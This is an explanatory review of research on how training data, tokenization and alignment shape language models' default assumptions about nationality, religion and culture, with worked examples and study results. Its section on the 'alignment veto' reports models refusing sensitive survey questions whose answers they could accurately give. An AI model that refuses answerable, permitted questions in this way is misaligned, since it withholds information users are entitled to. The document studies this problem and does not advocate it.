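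Accuracy was highest for items that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web corpus. It was lower for very rare items, as one would expect, but it also fell for those that appeared more than a million times. Many of these are ordinary Arabic words with a second meaning. *Makloube*, for instance, is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". Among frequently mentioned Arab places, the largest models identified about 70% of those whose names have another meaning and close to 90% of the others. Western names usually avoid this problem because their Arabic spellings only imitate the sound. (There are exceptions. "Yvonne" can look the same as "iPhone".)

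Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. The name of one Moroccan town is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight", and models did worse on names that were common in languages such as Persian and Urdu.

Tokenization makes this worse. Tokenizers usually give a very common word its own token, so a town and an ordinary word with the same spelling get the same embedding. Models did worst on names made of a single token, and the models with the largest Arabic vocabularies had the most trouble with them. Adding more Arabic text might therefore not close the gap, especially if it leads developers to use a larger vocabulary.

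In a second test, Naous and Xu examined what models choose by default rather than what they recognize. They left a blank in sentences that only an Arab name, dish or place would suit, and measured how often models rated a Western one as more probable than an Arab one. Models did this less often in English than in Arabic for nearly every type of item, although food and drink remained a problem in both languages. Words with several senses may therefore explain part of the Western preference in Arabic, but they can't explain much about defaults in English, the language of most of the audits.

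### What writers leave unsaid

MEMOed credits a document to a culture only if the document names it. An American recipe blog that never mentions America adds nothing to the American total, even though the model learns from it what an ordinary dinner looks like. The same is true of a tax guide that says "federal return" without naming the country. Because of markedness, the documents most likely to produce a default are therefore especially hard to find by searching for names.

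Writers' habit of leaving the default unstated can also distort tests of the models. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Black president" and "president". American writers rarely mention that a president is white, so "white president" is an unusual phrase. The researchers had 12 models label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, changing only the race mentioned in each. Many of the models wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative more often than sentences about most other groups.

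Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the word "white" makes these sentences unlike the text the models learned from. They don't conclude that the models are biased against white people. The results were similar whether they trained the models for the task or only prompted them, which points towards pretraining, and they found similar irregularities for gender and sexuality. But they present markedness as a hypothesis. They say that testing it would probably require training a model from scratch on text that marks every group consistently, which they leave for future work.

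If they are right, adding a label can change an answer even when the label matches the default. A model that defaults to a Christian whenever a story mentions a nurse might write quite differently about "a Christian nurse". In the tests that compared unlabelled metaphors and image descriptions with ones labelled American, the label itself could make the labelled ones differ, so those tests may understate how American the unlabelled answers are.

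### Output with almost no prompt

A model with little to go on should rely more on patterns from its corpus. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tested a version of this idea on SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with open corpora. They defined the novelty of an output y as its distance in meaning from the closest passage d in the corpus C:

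$$\text{novelty}(y)=\min_{d\in C}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\bigr)$$

where φ gives the embedding of a whole text. In practice, the researchers retrieved the 100 most similar passages for each output, compared them in more detail and divided the similarity by that of new human writing. A result of 1 means that the output is about as close to the corpus as something a person wrote independently.

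In one condition, the models continued 1,000 tokens of an existing document. In the other, base models started from nothing and chatbot versions received a neutral request such as "Generate a text". In both families, the output was closer to the corpus when there was no document to continue, particularly in short passages. With a document, SmolLM scored about 1.

This supports the idea that the corpus fills in what a prompt leaves open. But outputs can closely resemble passages in the corpus without matching its proportions. If half the weddings in a corpus take place in churches and a model writes 100 stories that are all about church weddings, every story could closely resemble a real passage. The set would then score as very close to the corpus, even though it doubles the share of church weddings. A tax question that names no country also gives the model far more context than an empty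 prompt does.

### Changing the corpus to test the cause

The most direct causal test is to train two models that differ only in their data. Penedo and colleagues did this to find out whether each step in cleaning web text improves a model. They kept the design, the tokenizer and the number of training tokens the same so they could attribute any difference in results to the data.

Wettig and colleagues ran an experiment even closer to the one needed here. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics, with varying amounts of religious text. The runs took about 360 hours of processor time in total on Nvidia H100 chips, which is modest for AI research. But they scored the models only on a test of general knowledge and a test of common sense, not on which religion or country the models assume.

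Models that small can't write convincing stories, but the probabilities they assign to words are still informative. A researcher could measure how likely "church", "mosque" and "temple" are after "They got married in a", and check whether "church" becomes more likely as the share of Christian text increases. The texts would need religion labels, which the existing topic categories don't provide.

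To test the nationality default, researchers could replace some pretraining pages about American public rules with similar pages about Canadian ones. For a control model, they would replace the same number of unrelated pages, to show whether any change to the corpus has the same effect. If American answers became steadily rarer as more American pages were replaced, and the control model's answers didn't change, that would be strong evidence that the corpus causes the default. Researchers could also keep the original pages but add "American" or "Christian" wherever the text only implies it, which would test markedness directly.

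None of the studies above ran such a test for nationality or religion. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on a very different corpus, 97.68% of which comes from Harvard Library's collections and leans towards American publications. But its developers didn't systematically vary the mixture. Comparing it with a modern model wouldn't isolate the effect of nationality either, because the two corpora also differ in date, size and type of writing.

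Training an existing model further on new text would take less compute than retraining it from scratch. If the model's defaults changed, that would show that data can change a default, but not that the original data created it. Even a clear result from a retrained base model might not hold for a chatbot, because developers change a model's behaviour again after pretraining.

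## What alignment training changes

The churches, clergy and royal families in the invented definitions came from base models, which had no alignment training, so alignment training can't have created those defaults. But it can change the defaults a base model has learned. It can strengthen a default by making the most common answer more frequent, weaken it by making other answers more frequent, or replace it with a different answer.

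This argument covers only defaults that researchers have seen in base models. Nobody seems to have compared a base model with its aligned version on the tax rules they assume or the religions they give to characters, so alignment could be the main source of those defaults. The argument is also weaker for recent base models, because their training data probably includes text written by chatbots, and they could learn habits from it that began in another model's alignment training.

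### How alignment could act on a default

Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result.

The people who write and rate the answers used in training bring their own assumptions. An example answer about pensions that explains Social Security without naming the United States teaches the model to do the same. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) notes that OpenAI said its raters for an early chatbot were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most later collections of human preferences don't report who the raters were. GPT-4 rated the answers for three of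 the four chatbots in that study, so any default in its judgments could spread to other developers' models.

Example answers can also contain stock material. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's alignment data. A large set of stories with church weddings could presumably make such weddings recur in a model's fiction too.

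Written principles may also influence a model's defaults, even when they hardly mention religion, as is the case with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Training a model to refuse sensitive questions can replace a default opinion with no opinion. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on varied output, Dhingra (2026) points out that uniform behaviour is desirable for safety but harmful for representation, so training that improves one can worsen the other.

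### When raters prefer familiar text

Raters may also prefer text simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe the reward for an answer y as

$$R(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log p(y)+\varepsilon$$

where q(y) is the answer's real quality, p(y) is its probability under the base model, α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and ε is noise. Training on rewards ideally multiplies each base probability by the exponential of R(y)/β, where a larger β keeps the model closer to the base. The typicality term then becomes an extra power of the base probability:

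$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{q(y)/\beta},\quad\text{where }\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

If raters favour typical text at all, α is positive and γ is above 1.

Suppose a prompt asks for an invented character's religion in one word. The base model answers "Christian" 60% of the time, "none" 30% and "Muslim" 10%, and all three answers are equally good. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The Muslim share falls by almost four fifths, although no rater objected to Muslim characters.

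This has the same form as sampling at a lower temperature, with T = 1/γ, so a power of 2 corresponds to T = 0.5. But the power applies to whole answers, while temperature applies to one token at a time. A user could reverse the effect on a one-word answer by sampling at T = 2. In a long story, the same setting would also make strange words and grammatical mistakes more likely.

For one-word answers of equal quality, raising the probabilities to a power strengthens the most probable answer but can't change which answer that is. With stories, it can change the default, because several stories can share a religion. Suppose the 60% for Christian characters is split evenly among six stories, while the 30% for non-religious characters and the 10% for Muslim characters each belong to a single story. Squaring gives the Christian stories a total of 0.06, the non-religious story 0.09 and the Muslim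 story 0.01. The default changes from Christian to non-religious because the most probable single story has a non-religious character.

A default can also change if the alternative is of higher quality. In the one-word example, "none" overtakes "Christian" if its reward is more than 1.39β higher, because the exponential factor must offset a fourfold difference. Without the typicality preference, an advantage of 0.69β would be enough. If raters prefer familiar text, developers therefore have to reward the alternative more to change a default.

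Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

The estimates are good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but they don't give the power γ for a real chatbot. They use log probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and γ also depends on β. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so if the more probable answer is usually clearer, part of α reflects real quality.

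### Where the variety goes

In the Tulu 3 family of open models, most of the loss of variety came before preference training. If typicality were the main cause, most of it should have come during that stage. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions write poems and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%, so about 70% of the loss happened before the model learned from any ratings. Some of that lost variety may have had little value, because base models often wander off the task.

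Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. To test whether fine-tuning caused this, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model then had a favourite image for four of five new topics, although none of those images appeared in its fine-tuning data. They conclude that base models already have these preferences and that fine-tuning reveals them.

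They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no lasting effect, and the model still used a river in 48% of its metaphors for time.

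Fine-tuning can introduce a preference as well as amplify one. Fortier and colleagues say it can only amplify, but in their own results the model learned an implausible image for time after five to seven copies of the example, less than 1% of the training set. The 3,053 lighthouse stories also suggest that real alignment data can contain a great deal of repetition.

Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training, reduced it. The training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through training, tested 13 models on 15 tasks, and found that the same method affected variety differently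 depending on the data.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same for a different trait. A preference for harmless options rose sharply with DPO in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct but hardly changed in Olmo 3 32B Think, which went through the same stages. The Instruct model's preference data consisted of ranked chat answers, while the Think model's consisted of ranked reasoning. DPO therefore does not always create a bias.

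Alignment does not always make output more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less or more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases.

Less varied output doesn't necessarily mean more bias about nationality or religion. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports Olmo 2 1B's scores on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference. The nationality score was 0.565 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.579 after preference training and 0.569 at the end of training, and the religion scores at the same stages were 0.414, 0.432 and 0.414. The differences between stages amount to a few sentence pairs. But the test measures stereotypes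 rather than defaults, and the model is very small.

### Countries and dialects before and after alignment

In one of the first comparisons across countries, Ryan and colleagues tested nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both now old, including versions from before and after alignment. On 245 survey questions, they measured how much closer each model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in each of six other countries. The table gives this difference in percentage points for Llama 2 and its chat version. A negative number means the answers were closer to the other country's.

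| Compared with | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models showed similar changes. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little relative to agreement with the United States, so the shift was away from some non-Western countries rather than towards the United States in particular.

The changes are small, and the base models' starting point is uncertain. A base model that handles multiple-choice questions poorly may spread its probabilities evenly across the answers, which would make it look closer to any country where opinion is divided. That could be why the base models seemed closer to Nigeria than to the United States.

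In the dialect test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English and tried to guess the secret word. Mistral 7B initially got about 8% right for every group. One version of supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between groups grew from about one percentage point to as much as 17.1 across the models. Preference training had much less effect.

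Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to score the chatbot Starling's answers during preference training. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in the names of 181 countries as answers. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated strongly (0.93) with Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling itself didn't pick up these preferences, and its ranking stayed close to its base model's. Preference training probably included few questions of this kind, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect Starling's answers. A biased reward model therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot trained with it has the same bias.

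Researchers have since found much larger changes in some models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China, while the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

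In six of the seven families, alignment moved answers in the direction associated with the developer's country. All three Western developers' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. A split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that their test can't detect. Their title attributes the bias to people rather than data, but they didn't vary the raters or the alignment data, so the title goes beyond their evidence.

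Every prompt named both countries, so the test measured favouritism, not which country a model assumes when none is named. In the audit of public rules, the assumed country depended much more on the prompt's language than on the developer's country. A model could favour China in a dispute and still explain American tax law to someone who asks about taxes in English without naming a country.

Alignment training can also shift different models in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between a culture's norms and a person's own preferences. After instruction tuning, Llama and Qwen gave more weight to personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral gave more to cultural norms.

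### The "alignment veto"

*I Am Aligned, But With Whom?* (Zahraei and Asgari, October 2025) introduced a test of values in the Middle East and North Africa. The later revision, *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, argues that models often have accurate information about opinion in the region but that safety training blocks it, an effect Zahraei and colleagues call the "alignment veto".

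Twenty-six models received 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries. The neutral version of each prompt named no nationality. Another version told the model to imagine being, for example, Jordanian, and a third asked how an average Jordanian would respond. All three versions appeared in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

When asked in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Some identical answers are reasonable, since neighbouring countries can have the same average on a four-point scale. But the surveys show real differences between the countries, and those differences don't shrink when the models are asked in Arabic.

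When the researchers plotted the answers, most models' neutral answers lay outside the clusters for all 16 countries. The researchers interpreted this as a Western default. The result shows that the default isn't typical of the region, but the study included no Western countries, so the neutral answers might have been just as far from Sweden's. Asking the models to answer as Americans, Swedes and Indians too would help settle whether the default is Western.

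The evidence against safety training comes mainly from refusals on 29 sensitive questions about subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had given to the answer options at the start of its reply. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the survey average. The withheld answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers given freely, and were more accurate in 19 of 23 aligned models.

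The researchers could also turn refusals on and off. In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the internal activity associated with refusal moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100% on a set of 20 questions. When they copied Tulu 3 8B's internal activity for a country it gave an answer about to one it refused to answer about, the model answered in 42 of 48 cases. These results are strong evidence that refusal can block an answer the model is able to give.

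This doesn't show that safety training caused the model's default values, but comparing the training stages of Olmo 3 32B is a more direct check. The table's refusal rates and accuracy scores come from the sensitive questions when the model was told to imagine being from the country. The last column gives the average distance between the model's neutral answers and opinion in the region, as a share of the answer scale.

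| Stage | Refused | Accuracy of answers given | Distance of neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.463 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.260 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.261 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.323 |

Refusals rose sharply after supervised fine-tuning, which supports the claim that later training adds them. But the base model refused more often than the fine-tuned one, so not every "refusal" comes from safety training. A base model may just fail to give a usable answer.

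The neutral answers moved much closer to regional opinion during supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of what we would expect if alignment had created a Western default. Part of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to answer survey questions at all. A model that always chose the middle of the scale could never be more than 0.5 from regional opinion and would usually be much closer, so the base model's distance of 0.463 looks more like trouble answering the questions than a foreign set of values. The last training stage moved the 32B model's neutral answers away from regional opinion again, but not the 7B model's.

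The accuracy of the withheld answers is also weaker evidence than it first appears. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, their average advantage disappeared, although their overall spread was still somewhat closer to the surveys. Human checkers found that 27% of a sample of 500 responses labelled as refusals contained a real answer. Excluding such cases slightly increased the advantage on the 29 questions, so mislabelling doesn't explain it.

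Zahraei and colleagues attribute the identical answers in Arabic to the script rather than to safety training, because the models' internal activity distinguished Arabic text from other text much better than it distinguished one Arab country from another. Switching to Arabic reduced the variation between countries by 51.9% in the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 22.6% in ALLaM, a model built for Arabic. In the base version of Olmo 3 32B, variation rose by 65.5%. The researchers think this was because the base model handled Arabic inconsistently, though it might instead mean that alignment contributes to the uniformity.

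Safety training therefore explains many of the refusals, but not where the neutral answers came from. Alignment also doesn't inevitably lead to refusal. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than ordinary ones, and it answered the sensitive ones more accurately than any other model.

### Correcting a default

Alignment can make a model more useful to people outside the United States, even when its developers don't plan it. Tulu 2's developers meant to train it in English, but Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of its supervised fine-tuning data was in other languages. The model's reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages they tested. A model that reads Swahili well is more likely to pick up clues about the user, though better comprehension doesn't change which country the model defaults to.

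Some defaults of finished chatbots look like the result of deliberate correction. For example, the American chief executives that models invented for Zheng and colleagues were mostly women. A model seems unlikely to learn this pattern from pretraining text alone. Developers may have rewarded characters who break stereotypes, and this training may have replaced one lopsided default with another. Without the base versions for comparison, this is only a guess.

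Prompting can recover some of the variety without retraining, because alignment makes some answers less likely but does not erase them. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the distribution was close to how often each state appears in an open pretraining corpus. For poems, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in the preference-trained Tulu 3 70B.

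Restoring the corpus's proportions doesn't necessarily make a model's outputs match a population. If the corpus contains far more about American institutions than Canadian ones, a model that reproduces those proportions will still mostly describe American institutions. To correct a default, developers have to decide which proportions they want and then train towards them.

### Models without a public base version

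Researchers could test this by giving the 60 questions about public rules, and a set of open story prompts, to the version of an open model such as Olmo 3 from each training stage. Base models would need a few worked examples in the prompt to answer in the right form, and the aligned versions should get the same examples. If the American share of the answers jumped after one stage, they could look through that stage's data for the cause.

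Each training stage starts from a model that the previous stage has already changed, so testing the stages in order doesn't fully separate their effects. To address this, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences. One uses supervised fine-tuning alone, and the others add preference training, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. The earlier stages mostly use balanced data so that the model has no strong preference when the last stage begins. The same design would work for defaults about nationality or religion.

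Outside researchers can't measure how alignment training changed the defaults of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't publish the base versions. Researchers can count how often a finished chatbot assumes the United States, but they can't compare that with how often the base version did. If the chatbot does so 75% of the time, alignment could have strengthened the default from 50% or weakened it from 90%.

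Comparing an old chatbot with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training, because the pretraining data, the alignment data and the hidden instructions may all have changed. An open base model from another developer can't stand in for the chatbot's own base model either, since Bladon and Bent found different starting points even among open models. A model labeled "base" may also have already been trained on instruction data. GLM 4, one of the seven base models they tested, had strong preferences between countries, perhaps because its developer had included such data in pretraining.

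The companies could run the comparison themselves and publish only the percentages for each stage, without releasing the base models.
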